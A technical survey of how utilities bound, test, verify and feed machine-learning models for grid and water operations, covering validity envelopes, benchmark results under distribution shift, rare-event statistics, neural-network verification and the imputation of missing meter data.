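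A utility can count such gaps. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) sets out a measure for doing so. If T is the set of combinations that occur in operation and S the set that occurs in training, the unseen share is

|T \ S| / |T|

where T \ S means the combinations in T but not in S. Suppose the training data include cold working days and mild holidays, all with the network intact. A cold holiday with the network intact then contains no new single value, so the unseen share is 0. But it contains three pairs of values (cold and holiday, cold and intact, holiday and intact), and the first pair is new, so the unseen share of pairs is one-third. The result depends on where the engineer places the boundary between "cold" and "mild".

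### Drawing a boundary around the combinations

Setting a separate range for each variable defines a box. A convex hull fits the data more closely. With two variables, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the training points. The hull excludes the box's empty corners, but it can still enclose gaps in the data. A density estimate measures how thickly the training points lie around a new point and rejects it if they are too sparse. A nearest-neighbour rule measures the distance from the new point to the closest training point, usually after dividing each variable by its standard deviation so that variables with larger numerical spreads don't dominate the distance.

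Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, note that most earlier work used boxes, although real plant data rarely fill one. They compared the convex hull with a one-class classifier, which learns a boundary around the training data and, like a density estimate, can exclude holes and sparse regions. They trained small neural networks on eight invented two-variable data sets, then used an optimiser to find the lowest predicted value inside each boundary.

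On a banana-shaped data set, the hull included the empty space inside the curve. The optimiser found a predicted value of −5.2 there, which was wrong by 8.52. With the classifier's boundary, the error was 0.11. The hull's error was also larger on four other data sets and almost the same as the classifier's on the remaining three. A loose boundary is particularly dangerous with an optimiser, because the optimiser searches for attractive predictions and some are attractive only because they are wrong. The same would apply to using a surrogate to search for cheap generator settings.

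Schweidtmann and colleagues also found holes and a separate cluster in the data from a sulphur recovery plant, where the model had 20 inputs. They had no physical model of the plant, so they could not check whether the boundary led to better control there.

The classifier's setting allowed it to leave up to 3% of the training points outside the boundary as outliers. This is a drawback for utilities because 3% of a year of hourly data is about 263 hours, and those could easily be the hours of storms and heat waves for which a utility most needs evidence.

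### What happens with many variables

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 variables, a new point almost never lies inside the convex hull of the training data. Using numerical representations of images, they measured the share of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 81 to 95% with 10 dimensions, 12 to 52% with 20, and 0 to 22% with 30, depending on the images and the representation.

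Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has 30 independent inputs, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A new hour typically lies √30 ≈ 5.5 units from the average. Along that same direction, the training hours have a standard deviation of 1, so the furthest of 26,280 hours (three years) reaches only about 4 units. The new hour is therefore outside the convex hull of the training data, even though it is ordinary. The utility would need about 47 million hours of data, or more than 5,000 years, to expect even one training hour to reach 5.5 units in that direction.

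Balestriero and colleagues conclude that lying outside the convex hull of the training data does not indicate poor performance, since image models do very well on such points. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, compressed the internal representations of image models to eight numbers or fewer with little loss of accuracy, and most test images then fell inside the hull. With 16 numbers, about half were inside, and distance to the nearest training image predicted errors better than whether an image was inside the hull. The two papers disagree about whether the models extrapolate, but both imply that the hull is a poor guide to error. Their test images came from the same collections as the training images, so neither result shows how a model behaves when conditions really change.

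*Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* compared these boundaries for models that predict a chemical compound's properties from its structure. The hull and density methods excluded the most test compounds, which limited the models' use. Distance methods excluded a more reasonable number, but the models were less accurate with some distance measures. Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013), in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, wrote that nobody had yet found an optimal method, and proposed distance thresholds that vary with the training data around each point.

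*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) discusses enlarging the hull to make it less strict. This adds a margin on every side but keeps the holes. There is less evidence from energy systems. In *Identifying the validity domain of machine learning models in building energy systems*, Rätz, Henkel and colleagues (2024) screened 15 methods of detecting unfamiliar data and tested five on building models. By adjusting each method to the particular model, they could approximate the region where the model was valid.

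For a utility, this favours an envelope with two parts. For the few variables they know matter, engineers can set limits, including forbidden combinations, in terms operators understand. For the remaining inputs, they can measure distance from the training data and set a threshold based on how the model's error grows with that distance in tests. The control room can compute the same distance live. A point beyond the threshold calls for a check or the fallback, though the prediction may still be right.

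Checking whether inputs fall within set limits cannot detect concept shift like the one that occurred during the French lockdown. The envelope therefore also needs a date and a list of outside changes that suspend it, such as a lockdown, a new tariff or a large customer connecting to the network.

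## Testing a model on conditions absent from its training data

Before a utility includes −8°C in a model's operating envelope, it needs evidence of how the model performs at that temperature, preferably from a version trained without data from such cold conditions. This evidence can come from past records, simulations or live trials. Tests on past records cost least, so it makes sense to run them first. If the model fails on last winter's data, the utility can skip a six-month trial.

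### Splitting the records by time, regime and layout

Suppose a utility trains a demand model on a random 80% of its hourly records and tests it on the rest. Each test hour has a 96% chance of having at least one neighbouring hour in the training data, and demand at three o'clock is usually close to demand at two and four. If the records include a 60-hour cold spell, about 48 of those hours would go into training and 12 into the test. The operator needs to know how well the model would predict demand in a new cold spell, but the score on those 12 hours would show how well it fills gaps in one it was trained on.

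A split by time, like ERCOT's, avoids this. The utility trains the model on records up to the end of one year and tests it on the following year. This shows the effect of gradual changes such as new rooftop solar, but a mild test year gives no evidence of how the model performs in severe cold.

To test a model on conditions absent from its training data, a utility can split the data by regime, holding back every hour of a particular kind. With five past storms, it can train five versions of the model, each without one storm, and test each version on the storm left out. It will probably then want a final version trained on all five, which leaves no past storm to test that version on. The evidence for the final version is therefore indirect, since it comes from earlier versions that were trained by the same method and performed adequately on the storms left out of their training.

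A surrogate can be tested in the same way by holding back whole network layouts from training, such as every case with a certain line out of service. A random split would put cases from every layout into both the training and test sets, so the test would miss the weakness on unfamiliar layouts that *LUMINA* also describes.

### Simulating conditions that have not occurred

Power companies rarely share detailed grid data, mainly because regulations restrict it. As *PGLearn* (2025) explains, most research on learned OPF therefore uses artificial data, often made by varying the demand in a standard test network. If researchers vary each customer's demand independently, the increases and decreases mostly cancel, so total demand changes little. For 100 equal customers whose demand each has a standard deviation of 12%, the total has a standard deviation of only 1.2%. Thousands of such samples would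 almost never include one with total demand 10% above normal.

Popli, Davoodi and colleagues (2024), in *On the robustness of machine-learnt proxies for security constrained optimal power flow*, tested surrogates on a Nordic benchmark grid while varying the pattern of demand, the generators in service, the network layout and generator costs. They found that the simple random sampling used in most published studies was not enough to make surrogates robust. One remedy, proposed in *A Principled Framework to Evaluate Quality of AC-OPF Datasets* (2025), is to sample total demand evenly across its whole range, so that very light and very heavy demand appear as often as ordinary demand.

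### ML-OPF-Bench: thirteen methods under two shifts

The broadest comparison of such surrogates under stress dates from October 2026. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ML-OPF-Bench*, tested 13 methods on standard networks with 30, 118 and 300 buses (connection points). Eleven of the methods handle DC-OPF or have a DC version, and twelve handle AC-OPF. They fall into three families:

- Three methods learn only from solved examples: linear regression, an ordinary neural network and a graph neural network.
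- Six add physics or costs to the training. Some penalise broken limits, one also penalises departures from the mathematical conditions for an optimum, and one learns by trial and error.
- Four combine a learned prediction with a further calculation, such as moving the proposed settings to the nearest feasible ones or solving the OPF again.

For each network, the researchers used 10,000 cases for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing. They then tested the models trained on the 118-bus network under two shifts, without retraining. The first raised the standard deviation of demand from 12% to 25% and kept the operating limits the same. The second replaced the demand with a heavily loaded, congested case and also changed the operating limits.

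The table shows results for AC-OPF. The prediction error is the average error in generator output as a percentage of average output. The last column shows the overload on the most overloaded line in each heavy-load case, averaged across those cases. An overload of 100% means the line carries twice its rating.

| Method | Error, normal demand | Error, wider spread | Error, heavy load | Worst line overload, heavy load |
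|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.306% | 1.549% | 87.063% | 124% |
| Linear regression | 0.518% | 1.917% | 100.550% | 338% |
| Neural network with penalties for broken limits | 1.088% | 1.919% | 69.080% | 257% |
| Neural network with optimality conditions | 0.669% | 2.267% | 90.142% | 167% |
| Neural network with reactive-power correction | 0.272% | 0.980% | 77.627% | 181% |
| Graph neural network | 0.958% | 7.153% | No valid power flow | – |
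| Penalty network, then OPF solved again | 0.000% | 0.000% | 0.000% | 0% |

Most methods performed fairly well under the wider spread of inputs, a form of covariate shift. The typical method's scores were about twice as bad for AC-OPF and three times as bad for DC-OPF. Under heavy load, every method without a full correction failed. The ordinary neural network ranked first among the AC methods under normal conditions, but under heavy load its worst line overload rose from an average of 0.5% to 124%.

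Part of this failure was unavoidable. The models receive demand as an input but not the operating limits, so they could not adjust for the change in limits. This made the test a case of concept shift as well as covariate shift. The penalties for broken limits did not help because they were based on the old limits during training. The test also goes directly from normal conditions to a very different case, so it doesn't show where between the two the models start to fail. A utility could find that point by raising simulated demand a few percent at a time, first with the old limits and then with the new ones.

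Only two methods kept violations low under heavy load, and both calculated with the new limits at the time of use. In AC-OPF, the successful method checks the predicted settings and solves the OPF again if they break a limit. Every normal test case on the 118-bus network triggered this second step, so the solver produced the good scores. The method took 564 milliseconds per case, against 433 for a conventional solver alone, so there is no reason to use the learned part on that network. On the 300-bus network, the method was about nine times faster than the conventional solver, but its second step failed in 108 of 1,000 cases.

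The DC-OPF results are more encouraging for learned models. The successful method there moves the predicted settings to the nearest point that satisfies all the limits. Under heavy load, it violated no limits, took about 7 milliseconds, and produced settings that cost 3.8% more than the optimum. A conventional solver took 420 milliseconds under normal conditions. The method's settings were still 13% away from the optimal ones, because the feasible point nearest to a poor prediction is seldom the cheapest.

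### Why accuracy did not predict feasibility

The cheapest settings usually lie exactly on a limit, because staying further inside it costs more. In the triangle of substations, for example, the cheapest secure setting for A is its 70 MW limit. A surrogate that was off by at most 1 MW, too high as often as too low, would be accurate to within 1.5% but would still exceed the limit about half the time. A surrogate that always output 67 MW would have a larger error but would never exceed the limit.

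The same pattern appears in the DC-OPF results of Liu and colleagues for the 300-bus network under normal conditions. The violation score is the sum of the average worst violations of generator and line limits, and a score of zero means there were no violations.

| Method | Prediction error | Violation score | Cost compared with optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with penalties | 1.170% | 0.550 | +0.019% |
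| Neural network | 1.789% | 0.991 | −0.152% |
| Linear regression | 2.413% | 0.490 | −0.003% |
| Network trained on cost and limits, without solved examples | 4.586% | 0.018 | +0.264% |

The last method has by far the largest error but also by far the smallest violations. Linear regression comes within 0.003% of the optimal cost but still breaks limits. This can happen because if one generator produces too much and a similarly priced one too little, the total cost hardly changes, but the power flows through different lines. A cost below the true optimum is a warning that the settings may break a limit, since the optimum is the lowest cost possible within the limits. Under heavy load in the AC test, the neural network's settings appeared to be 26% cheaper than the optimum.

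More training data improved accuracy much more than feasibility. Increasing the AC neural network's training set from 1,000 to 35,000 cases cut its error from 1.286% to 0.216% but reduced violations of reactive-power limits by less than half. In the DC version, violations of generator limits grew from 0.001 to 0.013 even as the error shrank. So a utility that judges a surrogate by prediction error alone could accept a worse one as an improvement.

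Linear regression shared the top rank under normal conditions. *Revisiting Deep AC-OPF*, a workshop paper, also found that simple linear methods could match neural networks that predict voltages. However, linear regression had the largest error under heavy load.

### Whether training on stressed cases helps

Evidence is mixed on whether adding simulated storms and heavy loads to the training data helps models handle those conditions. Afrin and Ardakanian (2026) summarise their earlier benchmark, STORM-OPF (2026), in *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction*. They found that methods that performed well under normal conditions could produce far fewer feasible answers under stress, and that training on stressed samples did not consistently fix this.

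Their newer experiment shows that the loss can be severe. They trained three methods on a small 14-bus network with each customer's demand within 10% of normal, then tested 1,000 cases of each kind. The table gives the share of proposed settings that were feasible before any correction.

| Test condition | DeepOPF | PINN | FSNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Extreme weather | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
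| Light load | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.6% |
| Demand moved to other areas | 50.9% | 7.5% | 99.5% |
| Heavy load | 79.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The three methods had similar results on the ordinary test. FSNet, which still worked well under the new conditions, searches for feasible settings each time it is used, much as the methods that worked well under heavy load in ML-OPF-Bench do. DeepOPF did better under heavy load than under light load, so a utility that simulated only peak load would have missed DeepOPF's worst failure.

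On a different task, *Learned Graph Bases for Neural Operators on Power-System Transients* (Bhattacharva and Bagchi, 2026) found a large benefit from including stressed, or heavily loaded, cases in the training data. The models it tested predict how 48 generators will swing in the 4.5 seconds after a fault, which helps to show whether the grid will stay stable. In one split, all 41 test cases were stressed and the training data contained no stressed cases, a setup called a zero-shot regime shift. In a random split, stressed cases appeared in both the training and test data, with 11 in the test. An error of 1 would be as large as the true movement.

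| Model | Normal load, faults on unfamiliar lines | Stressed, none in training | Stressed, some in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mathematical patterns | 0.051 | 0.833 | 0.174 |
| Patterns adjusted during training | 0.046 | 0.861 | 0.182 |

The models' predictions for stressed cases were close to useless when training included no such cases. The error was almost five times smaller when training did include them, but still more than three times the error at normal load. Some of the improvement may have come from the random split, which also let the models train on faults on the same lines as the test faults. But unfamiliar lines alone can't explain the failure, because faults on such lines caused little error at normal load. The error for the random split was also measured on just 11 cases.

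The scores depended far more on the split than on the model. For the model with fixed patterns, the average error over all 200 test cases was about 0.06 in the random split and 0.24 in the zero-shot split. A utility choosing by the scores at normal load would have picked the model with adjusted patterns, which was worse than the other on all 41 unfamiliar stressed cases. The two models' predictions also differed more on every one of those cases than on any normal one, so a large difference between models' predictions might serve as a warning in live use.

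These findings don't necessarily contradict STORM-OPF. A fivefold cut in average error is a large improvement for a forecast of generator movements, but an OPF surrogate can improve just as much and still produce a solution that violates a limit. After adding stressed cases to the training data, a utility still has to test the model on other stressed cases and on kinds of stress absent from that data.

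### Running the model beside current practice

The next step is to let the model make live predictions that nobody acts on, while operators continue to use the existing method. Tests on past records usually overstate a model's accuracy, because staff have since filled gaps and corrected faulty readings. In a live trial, the model gets the same late and incomplete data it would get in real use, and weather forecasts instead of the temperatures measured afterwards.

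For the trial to count as evidence, the utility has to fix the model version, define a failure in advance, and save each prediction before the outcome is known. The hypothetical utility from the previous section, which has to order its evening reserve by 4:30, would save the 4:00 forecast, its inputs, its arrival time, and the forecast from the similar-day method. A forecast that arrived at 4:35 would count as missing, however accurate it was. The utility could then compare the two methods on the same evenings.

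Forecasts are easy to score this way, because demand is the same whichever forecast the operator used. With an OPF surrogate, the grid never runs at the proposed settings, so engineers have to calculate the power flow those settings would have caused. Maintenance models are even harder to score, because if a crew replaces a bearing on its normal schedule a week after the model predicts a failure, nobody will know whether the bearing would have failed.

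The trial cannot reveal feedback shift because nobody acts on the predictions. A water company could test its pipe-burst model this way for a year without learning how its records will change once it starts lowering the pressure in high-risk districts. It could learn more by then acting on the predictions in a few districts and comparing them with similar districts where it does not.

The time of year also limits the trial, since the six months from April to September include no winter storms. The utility could start using the model in mild weather while continuing the trial on cold days, then use the model in more conditions as evidence comes in. However, it may never have enough evidence for the rarest conditions.

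### How little rare events can prove

Suppose a utility wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its model fails in fewer than 1% of severe storms. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of no failures in n independent storms would be 0.99ⁿ. The utility needs this to be at most 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

It therefore needs 299 storms without a failure. At two severe storms a year, that would take about 150 years. If the model failed once, the number would rise to 473.

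The same reasoning gives the highest failure rate p that is still consistent with n successes and no failures:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent trials without failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A model that gets through five storms without a failure could still fail in almost half of all storms. A model that fails in one storm out of five has a 33% chance of getting through all five. A single failure is much more informative, because a model with a true failure rate of 1% would have only a 4.9% chance of failing at all in five storms. One failure would therefore be strong evidence against a claimed rate of 1%.

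Counting hours instead of storms doesn't solve the problem. Five storms of 60 hours each give 300 hourly forecasts, apparently enough to prove a failure rate below 1%. But if the model misjudges how customers heat their homes in severe cold, it will probably be wrong for hours on end. A common approximation for the number of independent trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of hours in each storm and ρ is the correlation between failures within a storm. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 hours are worth 300 / (1 + 59 × 0.5) ≈ 10 independent trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%.

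The size of the errors is more informative than a count of failures. If the utility counts an error above 10% as a failure, five storms with errors of 1 to 3% are more reassuring than five with errors of 8 to 9%, although neither set includes a failure. To estimate the probability of failure from these errors, the utility would have to assume how errors are distributed in storms it hasn't seen, and a model whose errors rise suddenly at some temperature would violate most such assumptions.

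Simulation can provide 299 independent cases, or 100,000, but the calculated failure rate applies only to the simulated storms. If the simulation assumes that power plants keep running in the cold, adding cases won't show what happens when they freeze.

### Proving a property for every input in a region

Testing more points also leaves gaps between them. Formal verification covers those gaps by proving a statement about a neural network's output for every input in a defined region. This is possible because the most common kind of neural network consists of units that each calculate max(z, 0), where z is a weighted sum of earlier values. Each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output of z. As long as no unit switches between off and on, the network's output changes linearly with its input.

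A toy network might estimate the spare capacity on a line, in megawatts, from demand d:

margin = 30 − max(d − 70, 0) + ½ max(d − 90, 0).

The network's two units switch on at 70 and 90 MW, so its lowest predicted margin between 50 and 100 MW must occur at 50, 70, 90 or 100 MW, where the values are 30, 30, 10 and 5. This proves that the network predicts spare capacity for every demand in that range, including those nobody tested. At 115 MW, outside the range the proof covers, it predicts −2.5. The proof concerns only the network's formula, so it doesn't show that the real line has any spare capacity at 100 MW.

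A network with 150 units has up to 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of on and off, too many to check one at a time. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, wrote the problem as a mixed-integer program, a type of optimisation with yes-or-no variables, for which solvers can rule out large groups of combinations at once. Their networks label operating points as safe or unsafe under N-1 security. The solver searches a region for the point where the "safe" score minus the "unsafe" score is lowest. If the difference is still positive there, the network labels every point in the region safe.

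Verification of one neural network for a 9-bus power system proved that it labels every point as safe when each input is within the lowest 32.7% of its range. Conventional calculations put the true limit at about 31.7%, so the proof was correct about the neural network's output, but the region it covered included some unsafe points. Finding such errors requires combining verification with a physical calculation.

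The same search can improve a network. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis looked for small changes to the training inputs that made the network assign a wrong label, checked the correct labels by conventional methods, and added 1,152 such examples to the training data. Accuracy on separate test cases rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model of AC power* (2026) used optimisation to search for the inputs where a surrogate is most wrong, and found some with large errors in voltage and reactive power. This kind of search is a useful addition to a utility's random stress cases, which could easily miss such inputs.

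Size has been the main obstacle to formal verification. On a 162-bus power network, the solver produced no answer within 50 minutes. After researchers removed 80% of the neural network's connections, it took about 22 seconds. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) handles the size problem by formally verifying small power networks and checking medium-sized ones only by sampling.

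Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, handled power systems of up to 793 buses by calculating bounds instead of exact answers. Their method encloses each unit's output between straight lines and carries these through the neural network to get a guaranteed upper bound on the worst violation. If the bound is too high, the method can split the region into smaller parts and recalculate. They also used a quick version of the calculation during training to lower the bound.

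One of their surrogates for the 118-bus network caused no violations of generators' active-power limits in 5,000 test cases. By the formula above, violations should occur in fewer than 0.06% of similar cases. But the verified ceiling on violations was 606 MW, assuming the usual scale of 100 MW per unit, in a network whose normal demand is 4,242 MW. Training with the bounds reduced the ceiling to 114 MW. The true worst case could be anywhere between zero and the ceiling. Verification also covers unlikely combinations, such as one customer at 60% of normal demand while all its neighbours are at 100%. In the test cases, customers' demand tended to rise and fall together.

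Some upper bounds on violations are too loose to be useful. For one surrogate of the 793-bus network, the bound on generator violations was about 29 times the network's normal demand. Training with the bounds reduced the generator bound to 466 MW, but the bound on voltage violations was still 35% of nominal voltage. The method did prove that one surrogate for a 57-bus network never overloads a line anywhere in its input region.

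That region covers demand between 60 and 100% of normal for each customer, with all lines in service. The guarantee does not apply if a customer's demand reaches 101% of normal or one line is out, and the heavy loads on which the surrogates in ML-OPF-Bench failed would lie outside the region. A utility could verify a wider region, but the ceiling would rise, as Giraud and colleagues found when they compared regions of different sizes. The proof also assumes that the inputs are correct. If a faulty meter reports 90% of normal demand when the true figure is 110%, the input will appear to be inside the verified region, but the guarantee will not apply.

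## Handling missing, late and faulty measurements

Utility data have many gaps and errors, and a person or program has to decide what to give the model in place of each one before a forecast is due.

### How measurements go wrong

Tethys, a metering system on a municipal water network, has collected hourly readings from 24 buildings since January 2019. *The Tethys Dataset* (Amaxilatis, Sarantakos and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's records contain only 56.1% of the expected readings. Most of the missing readings were sent by radio but never arrived. The meters sit in pits under cast-iron covers, wind and birds move the antennas, and other equipment uses the same frequency.

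Some faulty meters record a wrong value instead of leaving a gap. Three of the 45 meters reported the same value for their entire record, and the data don't show whether they were stuck or in unused buildings. Another meter's only reading was 645,465,551, probably an error code or an overflow.

Software can also introduce errors. Tethys meters count the total volume since installation, and a program added up the totals of all the meters in each building. When one of two meters failed to report, the building's total fell by that meter's entire count. This created 205,200 impossible decreases, more than any sensor fault did in seven years. Using the missing meter's last reported total in the sum removed all of them.

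Meters also report at different intervals. Some meters in Tethys report every two hours, which creates a false alternating pattern in hourly consumption. Clock errors give accurate readings the wrong timestamp. If evening demand rises by 600 MW an hour and a logger's clock is an hour slow, the value it records for five o'clock is 600 MW too high.

Other data arrive too late. Stratigakos and Andrianesis (2025) note in *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* that weather data are sometimes published late and that operators can retrieve some wind-farm measurements only afterwards. Maintenance also causes gaps. If a utility services its sensors in spring, its records will show how the model performs without a particular sensor in April but not in January.

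Gaps can be rare and still follow a pattern. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Advanced Imputation Methods for Missing Values*, Stojcheska, Markovska and colleagues (2026) studied 17,428 commercial electricity meters in North Macedonia, after excluding those with outages longer than a week. Every meter had gaps, but they made up about 0.2% of all hours. They were most common at 2 a.m., at 6 a.m. and between 9 and 11 a.m., when many businesses are busy.

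### Rubin's three cases

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin classified missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. If x is the full set of values and m is the pattern of missing ones, the three cases are:

- **Missing completely at random:** P(m | x) = P(m). The pattern has nothing to do with the values. For example, interference from unrelated radio equipment blocks one water-meter reading in 50.
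- **Missing at random:** P(m | x) = P(m | observed part of x). The pattern depends only on values that the utility still has. For example, strong wind disrupts a thermometer's radio link, but a separate wind gauge keeps reporting.
- **Missing not at random:** the pattern also depends on the missing values themselves. For example, a thermometer's battery fails below −10°C, so its records contain no severe cold.

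In the wind example, engineers can estimate the missing temperatures from other windy hours, but in the battery example the thermometer has no readings from comparable hours. Engineers usually can't tell from the records alone which case applies, because the values they would need are missing. A second thermometer with a different power supply could provide them.

A storm can raise demand and, at the same time, remove the data needed to forecast it, because ice can bring down communication lines and power cuts can stop meters and weather stations from reporting. Yearly availability figures can hide this. If storms take up 1% of the year, and a station loses half its readings during storms and 0.5% at other times, it still delivers 99% of its readings over the year.

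### Filling the gaps

Filling a gap with an estimate is called imputation. The simplest method is to carry the last value forward, which assumes that the quantity has barely changed. This is standard in short-term wind forecasting. Stratigakos and Andrianesis tested it by randomly removing readings from 15-minute data for eight wind farms in New York State. When each gap lasted one reading, carrying the last value forward was the most accurate method and was almost as accurate as using complete data. When gaps lasted an average of 75 or 150 minutes, its accuracy fell considerably.

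Linear interpolation fills a gap with a straight line between the readings on either side. It assumes steady change and needs the later reading, so it can repair training data but not a live feed. *Load Forecasting in the Era of Smart Grids* (2025) instead averages demand at the same hour on the previous and next days. This assumes that neighbouring days are alike. A live forecast has only the previous day, so it would fill a missing Monday with Sunday's demand, which may differ.

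The best of three methods in the North Macedonian study combines a straight line with the usual value for that hour and weekday, taken from up to eight days before and after:

estimate = w × straight line + (1 − w) × usual value, where w = e^(−αd).

Here d is the number of hours to the nearest real reading, and α sets how quickly the straight line's weight falls as d grows. For gaps of one or two hours, the best α was 0, so the estimate was pure interpolation. For gaps of eight hours or more, it was 0.5, which gives the straight line a weight of only 14% four hours from the nearest reading. The table shows the average error on the 300 meters that Stojcheska and colleagues used to choose α.

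| Gap length | Average error |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.186 kWh |
| 3 hours | 0.262 kWh |
| 6 hours | 0.320 kWh |
| 12 hours | 0.354 kWh |
| 24 hours | 0.356 kWh |
| 168 hours | 0.369 kWh |

The error nearly doubles within 12 hours and then hardly grows, because the estimate relies almost entirely on the usual value. That is reasonable in an ordinary week, but in a lockdown or a cold spell the usual value would be wrong. The test placed its gaps at random, so few would have fallen in such periods.

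Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with random draws from a range of plausible values. The utility then runs the forecast on each version and measures how much the results differ. If k is the number of versions, W the forecast's ordinary error variance and B the variance between versions, the total is

T = W + (1 + 1/k) B.

Multiple imputation fills a gap with several plausible values and runs the forecast on each. Suppose neighbouring stations suggest that a missing temperature is −9°C, with a standard deviation of 1.5°C, and demand rises by 60 MW for each degree of cooling. The forecasts then differ by a standard deviation of 90 MW. If the forecast's ordinary error has a standard deviation of 150 MW, combining 20 forecasts gives a total standard deviation of about 176 MW. The usual form of the method assumes that values are missing at random, so that the observed inputs are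 a fair guide to the missing ones. Refitting the imputation model for each new gap can also take too long for a live forecast.

### Models that accept gaps

A missingness indicator is an extra input that equals 1 when a value is missing and 0 otherwise. It lets the model treat a filled-in value differently from a measured one. Using the indicator assumes that future gaps will have the same causes as those in the training data.

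Stratigakos and Andrianesis used such indicators to change the forecasting formula itself. Their linear model calculates

forecast = (w + Dα) · x,

where w holds the normal weights, α the indicators, and D the corrections that apply when inputs are missing. If a wind farm's latest reading is missing, the model gives more weight to its earlier readings, a neighbouring farm and the weather forecast. With 24 inputs that might be missing, there are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible patterns, so the researchers trained separate weights only for the few that mattered most.

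In the hardest test, about two-thirds of the readings were missing at any time. Dividing the patterns into just two groups gave better results than carrying the last value forward. With 20 groups, the error for forecasts 15 minutes ahead was 7.51%, compared with 2.58% with complete data. Forecasts four hours ahead lost less accuracy because they relied more on a weather forecast, which was assumed to be always available.

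GRU-D, a neural network that processes readings in time order, also uses the time since each input last arrived. It fills a gap with

γ × last value + (1 − γ) × long-run average,

where γ shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the gap lengthens, at a rate learned from the data. This assumes that old readings lose their value and that the average is the best guess once they have. In a deepening cold spell, the estimate moves in the wrong direction. If the last reading was −5°C, the average is 8°C and γ has fallen to 0.5, GRU-D fills in 1.5°C.

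Newer models such as SAITS learn which other readings in a series help most in filling each gap. *Filling in the Blanks* (Amaxilatis, Sarantakos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the Tethys buildings, compared SAITS with six other methods by hiding one hour from each complete day. With one model for all the buildings, the average error was 0.23 for SAITS, 0.13 for the best neural network, and 0.16 for a simple method that copies from the three most similar days. All seven methods did worse when trained on each building separately.

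The group's later analysis shows that hiding single hours is an unrealistic test. The hours in which at least 90% of active Tethys meters sent no data add up to 595 days, and the longest such outage lasted 135 days. The cause must have been in the shared data system, since so many meters would not fail at once. During such an outage, a method that fills one building's gap from other buildings' data has few or no readings to use.

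*T1* (2026) uses a somewhat harder test, removing single readings and blocks of 24 to 96 consecutive readings from public benchmark series, including records from electricity transformers. The new model's average squared error was 48% lower than that of the next-best method. In *Bridging Smart Meter Gaps*, Sartipi and Potenciano Menci (2025) found that large models pretrained on many kinds of time series could fill gaps of up to a day more accurately than older methods, but only in certain cases. Both studies created their gaps artificially, so neither shows how the models would perform if the whole data system failed.

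### Filling gaps with physics

State estimation finds the network condition that best fits all the available measurements and the laws of power flow. In its standard form, it minimises

Σ (measured value − calculated value)² / σ²,

where σ is each instrument's typical error. Control rooms have long used it to fill gaps and find faulty readings.

In the triangle of substations, A sends 90 MW to C, with 60 MW on the direct line and 30 MW through B. If the direct line's meter fails, the missing 60 MW can be calculated from the other two readings. If the meter instead sticks at 40 MW, the readings are 40 MW on the direct line, 30 MW through B and 90 MW at C, which can't all be right. With equally accurate instruments, the best fit is 81 MW sent from A, which implies 54 MW on the direct line, 27 MW through B and 81 MW at C. The direct line has the largest mismatch between the reading and the fit.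 Without that reading, the other two are both consistent with A sending 90 MW.

The method needs more measurements than unknowns and the correct network layout. If the direct line is out but the control-room software still shows it in service, correct readings of 0, 90 and 90 MW will look faulty.

Missing readings are simpler to estimate for water meters that count total volume. If a meter reads 10,000 litres before a five-hour gap and 10,600 after it, the building used 600 litres, and only the division among the hours is uncertain. Amaxilatis and colleagues divided such totals according to each building's usual weekly pattern. Direct readings covered 53.6% of hours, these estimates covered another 22.3%, and the researchers left the remaining 24.1% blank. A study of total demand can use both kinds of data, but a study of hourly peaks should use only the direct readings.

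### Illustrative example: a frozen temperature feed

Suppose a utility's temperature feed freezes at −5°C while the true temperature falls to −12°C. If each degree of cooling adds 60 MW of demand, the forecast is too low by

7 × 60 = 420 MW.

When a temperature feed sticks at an ordinary winter value, the missingness indicator stays at 0 because values keep arriving. The stuck value is also within the operating envelope. The hypothetical utility described earlier had evidence only down to −8°C, so the true temperature would have triggered the fallback, but the stuck value does not. If the fault is in the system that combines and forwards readings from the six weather stations, the utility's rule that all six must report in freezing weather is also satisfied.

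The fallback takes demand from a similar day and corrects it for temperature. If the correction uses the frozen feed, the result will probably be too low as well, although the fallback's 500 MW of extra reserve would cover an error of 420 MW. Using an independent temperature source would be safer.

If a program fills a gap by repeating the last measurement without marking it, the model receives the same input as it would from a frozen sensor. Every filled value therefore needs a label that stays with it through to the forecast.

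### When the pattern of gaps changes

A model can fail when the pattern of missing measurements changes, even if the weather and customers behave as they did in the training data. Suppose a thermometer dropped out at random during training, and the temperature during its gaps averaged 5°C. A model with a missingness indicator learns to forecast demand for about 5°C whenever the reading is missing. The utility then moves the thermometer to a site that loses power in ice storms, so its gaps occur at around −10°C. If demand rises by 60 MW for each degree the temperature falls, the forecast during those gaps is about 900 MW too low.

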